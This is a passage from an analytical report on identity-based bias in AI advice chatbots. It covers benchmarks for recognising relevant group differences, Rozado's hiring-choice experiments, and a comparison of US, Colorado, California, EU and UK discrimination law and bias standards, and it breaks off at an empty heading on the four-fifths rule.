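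An observer also cannot assume that a gap in women's favour is a deliberate correction. Llama 3 suggested slightly higher salaries to women in Kearney and colleagues' test, but nobody established why. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes hiring experiments in which models rated women and people of colour above White men, and warns against calling this a "fairness fix" because it may be an overcorrection from later training. A chatbot could avoid the problem by giving Claire and Daniel the same market range and offering both information about pay gaps. If Claire then asks for a figure that allows for a pay gap, the chatbot can show her the calculation and the risk.

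Users rarely state the traits that might call for simpler wording. For example, someone who asks in short, misspelled sentences how to appeal against the refusal of a benefit may have dyslexia, speak English as a second language or be typing on a phone in a hurry. Their writing style may affect how the system should explain the appeal, but it does not change their rights. It is therefore acceptable to answer in short sentences, but not to leave out the deadline or a possible ground of appeal. Demir and colleagues warn about paternalistic answers that assume diminished ability, and many users who like plain language would object to getting less information with it. A deployer could have the system write plainly for everyone and offer more detail on request.

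Immigration status can change the legal advice a person needs. A guilty plea to a minor charge might lead to a fine for a citizen but deportation for a non-citizen. The US Supreme Court held in *Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010) that defence lawyers must tell non-citizen clients when a plea carries that risk. If a user says she is not a citizen, giving her the same advice as a citizen would be dangerously incomplete. If she doesn't mention her status, the chatbot shouldn't guess it from her name or her English, and she may have good reason not to say. It can tell every user that anyone who is not a citizen should speak to an immigration lawyer before pleading guilty, so that non-citizens get the warning without having to disclose their status.

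### Testing whether models recognise relevant differences

A system can pass an ordinary bias test by ignoring identity, even where identity matters. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. Their own test measures "difference awareness", the ability to treat groups differently when there is a reason to.

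The test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Four sets concern facts, including US discrimination law and asylum. One legal question describes a shop that bans headwear. The shop can refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab. The other four sets concern values, such as whether to try to recruit more Black Americans into an occupation.

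Wang and colleagues calculate two scores. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly favours one group, N the number of questions on which it should do so, and W the number on which it distinguishes between groups that it should treat the same:

Difference awareness = A ÷ N

Contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + W)

If a model gets 600 of 1,000 "different" questions right but wrongly distinguishes between groups in 300 of 1,000 "same" questions, its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ 900, or 0.67. Both scores matter, because a model that always distinguished between groups could do well on difference awareness while treating groups differently where it shouldn't. Random guessing scores one-third on each.

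The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established bias tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might then deny it. Instructions that encouraged distinctions also led models to draw them where there should have been none.

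Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the four value-based sets with ten models, some of them much newer. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. To test this, they had each model decide first whether group membership mattered and only then answer the question. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna show the benefit and the cost:

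| Question set | Difference awareness, direct answer | Difference awareness, two steps | All answers correct, direct answer | All answers correct, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2% | 41.9% | 57.1% | 68.9% |
| Harmful phrases | 27.1% | 43.6% | 59.5% | 68.9% |
| Affirmative action | 76.8% | 89.7% | 60.4% | 51.9% |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 60.5% |

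On affirmative action, the model decided in the first step that group membership mattered in 96.7% of cases, although it actually mattered in half. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct first step, the model's accuracy rose to 85.9%. At least on that subject, the main difficulty was deciding whether group membership mattered.

These scores are only partly relevant to advice. The "correct" answers in the value-based sets reflect particular values, and someone who opposes affirmative action would consider some answers marked wrong to be correct. Wang and colleagues accept this and let users choose which sets to apply. The legal set is closer to what people ask an advice system, but it comes from only 66 hand-collected scenarios, reworded many times. The whole test also omits medical reasons for treating groups differently. The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *In-Situ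 Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), Qwen3 30B's difference awareness ranged from 0.44 to 0.55 across 22 versions of the prompt on one of the factual sets, which appears to be the legal one.

### Fairness between individuals and between groups

Individual fairness means treating people alike when they are alike in the relevant respects. Group fairness compares results across groups, such as the shares of men and women who get a loan. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, argues that it can be impossible to achieve both, because equal results may require treating similar people differently. The Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank, published his report in January 2026.

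Rozado had 20 models choose between two people in 24 scenarios. The chosen person gained something in half of them, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and lost something in the rest, such as a job or a home. The models saw a document for each person, such as an application letter, labeled with a name and gender. Every model judged each pair of documents twice, with the genders swapped the second time, so neither sex had better documents overall.

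When the choice was favourable, the models picked the woman in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions. Removing the stated gender but leaving the names reduced this to 54.1%. When the choice was unfavourable, they picked the man in 51.3% of decisions, which is close to even. Differences between ethnic groups were extremely small or absent. The models picked the first person listed in 57.2% of the favourable gender decisions, so order mattered about as much as gender. Language models had written all the documents, so real applications might give different results. Forcing a choice between candidates may also have affected the results. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) also found a preference for women when models compared two CVs, but reports that it largely disappeared when they rated each CV separately.

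The strongest reply to Rozado's framing is Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). Binns, who later co-wrote the study by Kearney and colleagues, argues that the apparent conflict results from applying fairness measures without asking where the unfairness comes from. In a passage quoted in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), he writes that consistency and egalitarianism "do not conflict at the level of principle".

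Rozado's own experiment supports this reply. Men and women had the same documents, so a model that judged only the documents would have picked each sex half the time. The preference for women treated individual men unfairly and the two groups unequally, and removing it would have fixed both problems.

The measures can still conflict when groups differ in relevant facts. Suppose a benefits checker has 200 users in group A, of whom 100 qualify, and 200 in group B, of whom 40 qualify. It answers yes for everyone who qualifies and wrongly answers yes for 10% of those who don't. Group A gets 100 correct yeses and 10 wrong ones, so 91% of its yeses are correct. Group B gets 40 correct and 16 wrong, so 71% are correct. A yes is therefore less reliable in group B, even though the checker applied the same standard to everyone.

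A system with imperfect predictions can sometimes equalise both the rate of wrong yeses and the reliability of a yes, although Rozado says this is impossible. This checker could do it, but only by wrongly turning away at least 75 of the 100 people in group A who qualify. That would be unfair, so the example supports Binns's advice to look for the cause of a gap before trying to close it.

Advice also differs from Rozado's scenarios because helping one user usually doesn't disadvantage another. Only one of his two candidates can get the promotion, but improving a benefits checker's answers for disabled users takes nothing from anyone else. A gap between groups can therefore be a reason to help the worse-served group without treating any other user worse. His recommendation to remove signs of identity and monitor results by group makes sense for choosing between job applicants, but in an advice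 system, removing those signs might delete the mention of pregnancy from a question about abdominal pain.

### When experts disagree about relevance

A test for bias in medical advice depends on someone judging that the patient's identity is irrelevant. Kearney and colleagues relied on one doctor, Ann Hui Ching, who reviewed the medical prompts and labelled which answers should depend on the user's identity. Her review let the researchers treat any consistent difference between groups as bias.

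A second doctor might have disagreed with some of the first doctor's labels. If the second doctor thought a fever of several weeks was more urgent at 80 than at 25, giving both patients the same advice would be a mistake, and the models' tendency to send older users to a doctor less often would look worse than Kearney and colleagues reported. For a different symptom, a disagreement might instead justify a difference in advice.

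Experts sometimes disagree about which differences in advice are acceptable. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), physicians and health equity experts assessed pairs of answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model, to questions that differed in the patient's identity. The health equity experts were more likely to say the ideal answers should differ. On one set of questions, they also reported bias in 18.3% of pairs, compared with 12.7% for the physicians, although the margins of error overlap.

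A majority vote of experts would be a weak way to decide whether identity matters to the advice, because experts can share a mistake. Young and Matthews cite a study in which half of a sample of White medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. The participants with these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower. An expert who says that identity matters should therefore have to give a medical reason and evidence for it. If competent experts still disagree after seeing the evidence, the auditor can report the question separately, since the system would not be shown to be biased whether it gave people the same answer or different ones.

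### A test for an acceptable difference

The default is the same substance for everyone, and whoever defends a difference should be able to answer yes to four questions:

1. **Is there a specific reason?** The defender should name the content that changes and the rule or evidence that requires it. "Women need more reassurance" would fail, but "the recommended dose is lower for women" would pass.
2. **Is identity the best fact available?** The system should use a more direct fact if it can get one, such as whether the user could be pregnant.
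3. **Does the system know the trait?** The user should have stated it for this purpose or confirmed it when asked. Otherwise, the system can give everyone an answer that covers both possibilities.
4. **Would the user endorse its use?** The system should be able to explain the difference openly, and an informed user should have no good reason to object.

A user's approval isn't enough to justify a difference in advice, because people can endorse a stereotype about themselves. The test also requires advice to differ when a stated trait changes the correct answer, as with the age limit or the guilty plea.

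The test does not settle whether Claire should get a higher figure to offset a pay gap. She might endorse the higher figure, but people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether a chatbot should correct for other people's discrimination. The test also does not settle whether to make medical adjustments on which the evidence is divided.

Protective limits for children raise another difficulty. OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it predicts are under 18, so the limits depend on an inferred trait, and many 16-year-olds would object to them. Asking for the user's age is a poor alternative because a child can lie. A parent might accept that some adults will be mistaken for minors if this protects children, but an adult who cannot get a frank answer about an eating disorder might not.

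## What discrimination law requires of AI advice

Most discrimination laws regulate the decisions institutions make about people, such as setting pay, refusing a loan or choosing a tenant. A chatbot that tells Claire to ask for $118,000 makes no such decision, so its deployer may not be covered by laws that would apply to an employer who offered her $6,000 less than it offered Daniel. Some laws do cover advice, but few of them require a company to look for bias, and none of those discussed here specifies how large a gap in advice must be to be unlawful.

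### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a legally protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens one protected group more than another without sufficient justification. British and EU law draw a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.

If an employer lowered Claire's offer because she is a woman, that would be disparate treatment, even without hostility towards women. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a city department took larger pension contributions from women because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court accepted the average but held that the department could not treat an individual woman as if she matched it. A chatbot that gives Claire a lower figure because women typically earn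 less relies on the same reasoning as the department.

A counterfactual test is good evidence of this kind of bias, but it does not show whether the company that deployed the chatbot intended the bias. A claimant could argue that sex changed the answer, so the answer differed "because of" sex. The company could reply that it never chose to use sex and did not know the model was using it. That reply is much weaker if an audit had already shown the company the difference in answers.

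Advice can have a disparate impact even when it applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose a chatbot tells all users to ask for $10,000 more than they earn now. Claire earns $108,000 and Daniel earns $114,000, so it tells her to ask for $118,000 and him to ask for $124,000. A counterfactual test that swapped their names would find no bias. But if the women who use the chatbot generally earn less than equally qualified men, the rule carries that pay gap into their new jobs.

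American courts developed the idea in employment cases. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black than White workers, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. Under the rules Congress wrote into law in 1991, a claimant must first show that a practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the claimant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. For the salary chatbot, an obvious alternative is to give everyone the market range for the job.

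### Whom the main American laws bind

Neither version of the salary chatbot would normally break Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination. Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, and a company that coaches job applicants is none of these. In 2024 a federal court in California let a claim proceed against Workday, a maker of hiring software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent when it screened applicants. Claire's chatbot does not act for the employer. New York City's audit law for hiring software does not cover the chatbot either.

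The employer remains responsible for the salary it pays. Colorado's equal pay law lets employers justify a pay gap between the sexes only by listed reasons, such as seniority, merit or experience, and negotiation is not one of them. An employer in Denver who paid Claire less than Daniel for substantially similar work could not easily defend the gap by saying she had asked for less. But she would have to discover the gap first, and she would have no equivalent claim against the chatbot's deployer.

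Credit and housing law go further. The rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbid lenders from discouraging prospective applicants because of a protected characteristic, so a bank's chatbot could break the law before anyone applies. The Fair Housing Act has long covered "steering", in which an estate agent guides buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of the buyers' race, even though buyers are free to ignore the advice. In both cases, however, the adviser takes part in the transaction. A general-purpose chatbot that gave the same advice would be harder to bring within either law.

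### Colorado's replacement for its AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included both unlawful treatment and unlawful impact. The act never took effect, and Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement in May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit delays it. Davis Polk, another law firm, reports that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and detailed consumer disclosures.

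Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, as signed, requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain bad outcomes and offer a way to contest them. It does not require companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination or test for it. Older laws still govern discrimination itself. Under them, a developer or deployer can be liable for a decision that a covered system influenced, with fault divided between the two companies. The developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for, and neither company can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination.

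The Act covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person in employment, education, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must meet two conditions:

- It is more than a trivial factor in making the decision.
- It affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

Claire's own use of a chatbot almost certainly falls outside this definition. But if a recruiter pastes her CV into the same chatbot, asks what to offer her and offers the $118,000 it suggests, the employer has used the output to decide her pay. It then owes her the notice and explanation that the Act requires, even if the chatbot gave Claire the same answer.

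The definition does not explicitly require that an institution make the decision, so a lawyer might argue that Claire's choice of what to request is a decision about her compensation. The rest of the Act makes this reading awkward, because the chatbot's deployer would have to write to Claire within thirty days to explain a decision she had made herself.

The Act also excludes technology that talks to consumers in natural language to inform them, answer questions or make recommendations. The exclusion applies only if nobody markets, configures or intends the tool for consequential decisions, and if its acceptable use policy prohibits people from using its content in them. Most general-purpose chatbots could meet these conditions with a paragraph in their terms of use, but a product sold to a county office for deciding benefit claims could not. The exclusion therefore depends largely on what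 the company says about its product, and a tool does not lose it by giving biased answers.

### Notice, explanation and review in Colorado

Suppose Claire gets the recruiter's offer and it counts as an "adverse outcome", which includes materially reduced or less favourable pay. The employer should already have told her, directly or through a prominent public notice, that it uses automated technology. Within thirty days of the decision, it must describe the decision in plain language, explain what part the technology played and tell her how to find out which system it used and what data about her went into it. She can ask to correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for a review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by a trained person who has authority to change the decision.

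These rights could help someone whose file contains a mistake, but they are poorly suited to finding bias. Claire's file may contain no mistake, and she could receive an accurate account of her data without learning that Daniel got $6,000 more. The Act does not require anyone to compare decisions across groups.

Enforcement is also limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and individuals get no new right to sue. Until 2030, companies generally get sixty days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the Act would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

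### The draft rules and the objections to them

The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law published the first version, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in August. It would require a company to identify any inference about a person that contributed to a bad outcome, such as a guess about socioeconomic status based on job history and address. A company that could not accurately explain the main reasons for the outcome would be in breach. Human reviewers would have to be independent of the original decision where feasible, and they could not use automated decision-making technology in their review.

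The duty to explain inferences would be the most useful part for uncovering bias, because users normally cannot see what the system guesses. But it would be difficult to meet with a language model. If the recruiter asked the chatbot why it had suggested $118,000, it might produce a plausible paragraph about the Denver job market even if Claire's name had lowered the figure. Only repeated tests with different names would reveal the name's effect.

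The August draft also defines financial and lending services as loans, payments, deposit accounts, check cashing and instalment plans. Investment and pension advice are not on the list.

The Department published a revised draft on 6 October. According to Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the main change to the test for material influence is a presumption that a system influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output and the outcome was consistent with it. A company could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that someone had independently reviewed substantial other information.

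Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. The presumption would apply in such cases. But the employer, not Claire, has the evidence of how the decision was made. If she had to prove that the recruiter relied on the chatbot, few companies would need to worry about the Act. A rebuttable presumption puts the burden on the employer, and a company that keeps records of its reviews would have a defence.

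Businesses also want more time to comply and fewer disclosure requirements. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the obligations, and objected to having to name each source of personal data and hand over scores. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, asked in September for enforcement to start in January 2028 and argued that several provisions exceeded the Department's powers. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, had already called the "materially influence" threshold too low and compared it unfavourably with California's.

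Consumer groups fear the opposite problem, that deployers could use some of the draft's provisions to evade responsibility. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay gave this warning in joint comments filed in October, though they welcomed the draft as a step forward. Even the strictest version of the rules would mainly improve disclosure and review, because the statute does not require testing.

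A companion law, the Chatbot Safety Act, applies more directly to advice. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. It forbids companies to present chatbot output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services, so a deployer could not market a chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer. The Act does not address whether the chatbot gives men and women the same answer. It requires operators to estimate users' ages and protect teenagers, which means they must treat some users differently based on an inferred trait.

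### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 Act. Its complaint alleged several violations of the US Constitution, as HR Dive (2026) reported. The US Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), it was the department's first intervention in a case against state regulation of AI.

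Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, summarise the government's equal protection argument against the Act. The government argued that requiring developers to avoid unequal results would force them to treat people differently by race or sex. It also argued that the Act's exemption for efforts to promote diversity would allow a kind of discrimination the government opposes.

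Colorado repealed the Act before the court could rule on this argument. A magistrate judge had suspended enforcement in late April at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and the state. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. xAI had 28 days after the adoption of new legislation or implementing rules to request the injunction or amend its complaint. The case was still pending when Polis signed the replacement in May.

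The replacement removes most of what the Justice Department attacked. It does not require equal results and has no exemption for diversity programmes. xAI could still object to compulsory disclosures, but that would be a different case and probably a harder one to win, since companies have long had to explain why they refuse credit.

A law that directly regulated a chatbot's answers would face a more serious constitutional objection. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its discrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites with a message she opposed. A developer might argue that its chatbot's advice is also protected speech. The analogy is imperfect because few developers would claim that they want to express a message by giving women lower salary figures.

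### California's automated-decision rules

California's new rules under its consumer privacy law also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer systems than Colorado's Act. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A system falls outside the rules if a reviewer understands its output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The rules probably would not cover the recruiter who considers the chatbot's figure alongside Claire's CV, and they certainly would not cover Claire's own use.

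Where the rules do apply, a business generally has to let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Some hiring and admissions tools are exempt from this requirement if they work for their purpose without unlawfully discriminating, so a company relying on the exemption has a reason to test its tool.

Separate California regulations on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, create a similar incentive. In a dispute over an automated hiring system, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to both the claim and the defence, as are how recent the testing was and what the employer did about the results. The regulations reward careful employers but don't specify which tests to run. They don't help users of advice chatbots, because there is no employment decision to dispute.

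### The EU AI Act

The European Union imposes the most detailed duties on bias, but they apply mainly to systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. The Act lists high-risk uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. It also classifies AI as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or part of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

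The classification depends on the intended purpose, which the company that markets the system sets through its instructions and advertising. The same subject can therefore fall on either side of the line:

| Subject | Likely to be high-risk | Likely to fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and jobs | A tool that helps an employer assess candidates or decide promotions | A chatbot that helps Claire choose a salary request |
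| Benefits | A tool that a public authority uses to assess whether someone qualifies | A charity's chatbot that explains the rules to claimants |
| Money | A tool that assesses a person's creditworthiness | A chatbot that gives general budgeting advice |
| Law | A tool that helps a judge apply the law to a case | A chatbot that tells a tenant how to recover a deposit |
| Health | Diagnostic software that needs an outside assessment as a medical device | A general-purpose chatbot that someone asks about a headache |

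The hardest cases are products that give advice on behalf of an institution. The category covers systems that evaluate eligibility, so it would include a benefits checker on a public authority's website that told people they did not qualify, even if the authority described the result as guidance and left the formal decision to an official. A company that adapts a general-purpose model for one of the listed purposes also takes on the legal duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for placing a system on the market.

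Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. These duties are useful, but balanced data does not guarantee equal answers, because a system prompt or stored memory can introduce a difference later.

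Article 9 requires tests of the system itself against metrics and thresholds that the provider defined in advance. The Act does not name a metric or set a threshold. Technical standards will supply some of the detail, but a provider could meet the wording of Article 9 by measuring a gap between groups, a counterfactual difference or something else suited to the product.

Bias tests often require the data that privacy law protects most strictly, such as people's ethnicity. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as enacted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases, if it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other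 AI systems and to deployers. The extension would matter more for advice than the original rule, since most advice chatbots are not high-risk.

The ban on sharing the data is a sensible protection, but it could complicate an audit because an outside team may need the same records to check the provider's result. Counterfactual tests with invented users avoid this problem, but they cannot measure how often a system misleads real people in each group.

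The AI Act's main high-risk duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to a later date for AI in regulated products. Until then, a person in the EU who gets worse advice must rely mostly on older equality law, which forbids direct and indirect discrimination by race or sex in services offered to the public. Equality law covers an ordinary chatbot more readily than the high-risk rules do, but it does not require the deployer to test anything.

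### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2024 the US agencies responsible for civil rights, employment, credit, housing, health and consumer protection promised in a joint statement to apply existing discrimination law to automated systems. They identified unrepresentative data, opaque models and poorly designed uses as possible sources of discrimination. On disparate impact, the statement is now mainly of historical interest.

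In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The agencies then acted in each of the main fields:

- **Employment:** In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact.
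- **Credit:** In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would not support such claims.
- **Housing:** In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulations.

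The Justice Department also repealed its own disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money, in December 2025.

An executive order cannot amend a statute, so individuals can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, which explicitly covers it, and under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 also covers it. But they now have less help from the agencies. This is a considerable loss because these claims depend on comparisons between large groups, and agencies can demand records that an individual would struggle to obtain.

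The direct effect on advice is smaller, because federal law already covered so little of it. But the change does affect which evidence is likely to interest federal agencies. Disparate treatment remains unlawful, and a counterfactual test showing that a bank's chatbot discourages women is evidence of it. Agencies would be less interested in a gap between groups in the same chatbot's answers, even if that gap left more people worse off.

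The administration has also moved against state laws. Executive Order 14281 asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. A second order, in December 2025, created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg treats the intervention against Colorado as part of this campaign, along with a legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a further federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

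According to the December order, Colorado's ban might force AI models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups. This argument has some force for predictions. If Claire asks what employers in her field usually pay women, an honest answer may be lower than the figure for men. But the argument has little force for her actual question, because recommending that she ask for $124,000 doesn't state anything false.

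### Laws that reach advice directly

Great Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers advice more clearly than any of the AI laws. It binds anyone who provides a service to the public, "for payment or not", so it can apply to a free chatbot. Under the Act, giving someone a worse service than the provider usually offers counts as refusing them service. If a chatbot gave disabled users less accurate answers about their benefits because of their disability, its deployer could be liable for direct discrimination. If a neutral feature caused the difference in accuracy, the deployer would have to show that the feature was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

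Under the Act, once a claimant proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the deployer has to disprove it. A published counterfactual test of the product might supply some of those facts, but the Act does not require a private deployer to run or publish one.

Health care in the United States has a narrower rule. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies it to "patient care decision support tools" and requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify which tools use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The old kidney equation, with its multiplier for Black patients, would very likely count as such a tool. A hospital's symptom checker would plausibly be covered if it helped decide who should see a doctor. The rule would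 not cover a general-purpose chatbot that answered the same question, because its developer isn't a federally funded health provider.

British financial regulation comes closest to requiring firms to measure differences in outcomes between groups. A firm that gives a regulated personal recommendation on investments must take reasonable steps to ensure that the recommendation suits the client. Under the Consumer Duty set by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), firms must also monitor the outcomes their retail customers receive, including whether some groups fare worse than others. A regulated pension adviser that used a chatbot would therefore have to look for such differences, but could choose how to measure them. These duties do not apply to general-purpose chatbots, which the FCA regards as unregulated.

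| Law | Does it cover advice to a user? | Does it require bias testing? | Does it name a measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment, credit and housing statutes | Rarely, mainly when the adviser takes part in the transaction | No | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Generally no | No | No |
| Colorado Chatbot Safety Act | Yes, but not for bias between users | No | No |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | No | No general duty | No |
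| EU AI Act | Only if the product's intended purpose is high-risk | Yes for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | No, the provider defines the metrics |
| US health rule under section 1557 | Yes, for tools that support care in federally funded programmes | No, but providers must make reasonable efforts to find and reduce risks | No |
| Great Britain's Equality Act 2010 | Yes | No | No |
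| UK Consumer Duty | Yes, for regulated firms | Firms must monitor outcomes across groups | No |

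## What a bias standard must specify

None of the laws that cover AI advice sets a numerical limit on how much Claire's answer may differ from Daniel's. A bias standard could set that limit and specify how to measure the difference. But most published documents on AI bias explain how to manage it and leave companies to decide how much is acceptable.

### Standards for process and standards for results

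A process standard sets out what an organisation must do, such as keep records, assess risks and name someone responsible. A results standard sets out what the product must achieve, for example that the average salary a chatbot tells women to ask for must be within $1,000 of the average for men who ask the same questions. A deployer could meet a process standard while its chatbot told women to ask for $6,000 less than men, as long as the deployer had measured the difference, recorded who accepted it and scheduled a review.

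The European draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, takes the process approach. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN. One provider could tolerate a gap of $500 and another $10,000, and both might comply.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis, which is a good reason to leave numerical thresholds out of a general standard. They propose that a general standard define the types of test and the evidence a company must produce, and that a "profile" for each sector add the thresholds. A profile for medical triage, for instance, could set minimum rates for correctly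 identifying people who need care and people who do not.

This division makes sense, but it depends on somebody writing the profiles. Without them, each company still sets its own limit. Process requirements remain useful in the meantime, because they make a company look for bias and keep records that an outsider can inspect. They can also cover harms that nobody yet knows how to measure.

### What a results standard has to fix

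Two competent auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot if the standard leaves them room to choose what to test. A results standard therefore has to settle six matters in advance. The last column of this table shows what it might say about a salary chatbot:

| Matter | What the standard must say | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Which model, system prompt, memory and retrieval settings the verdict covers, and which changes end it | The public product with memory switched on; a new model or system prompt requires a new test |
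| Questions | What the test asks and how the tester selects the questions | Requests for a starting salary in the occupations users ask about most |
| Groups | Whom the test compares and how it signals identity | Women and men, signalled by first name in half the questions and by stated gender in the rest |
| Measure | What the tester calculates, and how refusals count | The average difference in dollars between copies of the same question; refusals reported separately |
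| Threshold | The largest acceptable gap | $1,000 overall and $2,000 in any one occupation |
| Uncertainty | How sure the tester must be, and what happens if the result is unclear | A pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval is within the threshold |

A bias standard must specify the system version because small technical changes can alter advice considerably. In the pain study by Young and Matthews, one model recommended a high opioid dose far more often when run through a commercial service than when run as a compressed copy on a local computer. A pass for one version would be weak evidence about the other.

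The example has two thresholds because an average can hide opposite errors. If a chatbot suggests $6,000 less to female engineers and $6,000 more to female nurses, and the test includes equal numbers of questions from each group, the average gap is zero. A limit for each occupation would catch both errors, but testing many occupations also makes it more likely that one will show a large gap by chance.

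The auditing company Eticas grades systems on their worst result for this reason. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates the method with a privacy test in which GPT-4 disclosed email addresses in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials as the prompts pushed it harder. GPT-4 received an E, the lowest grade, because of the worst result. Eticas also varies its thresholds by harm. Its top severity level starts at 60% when a model reveals details that a user put into the conversation, but at 30% when it reveals personal data memorised in training, because people don't know about that exposure. A bias standard could likewise allow a smaller gap in advice about chest pain than in advice about a minor rash.

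However, Eticas publishes these thresholds only for worked examples and keeps the rest of its calibration private. A bias standard should publish all its thresholds, because deployers and users need them to challenge a grade.

The wording of a limit also matters. Bisconti and Galisai explain that in European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A chatbot that exceeded a limit worded with "should" would not fail the standard.

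### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

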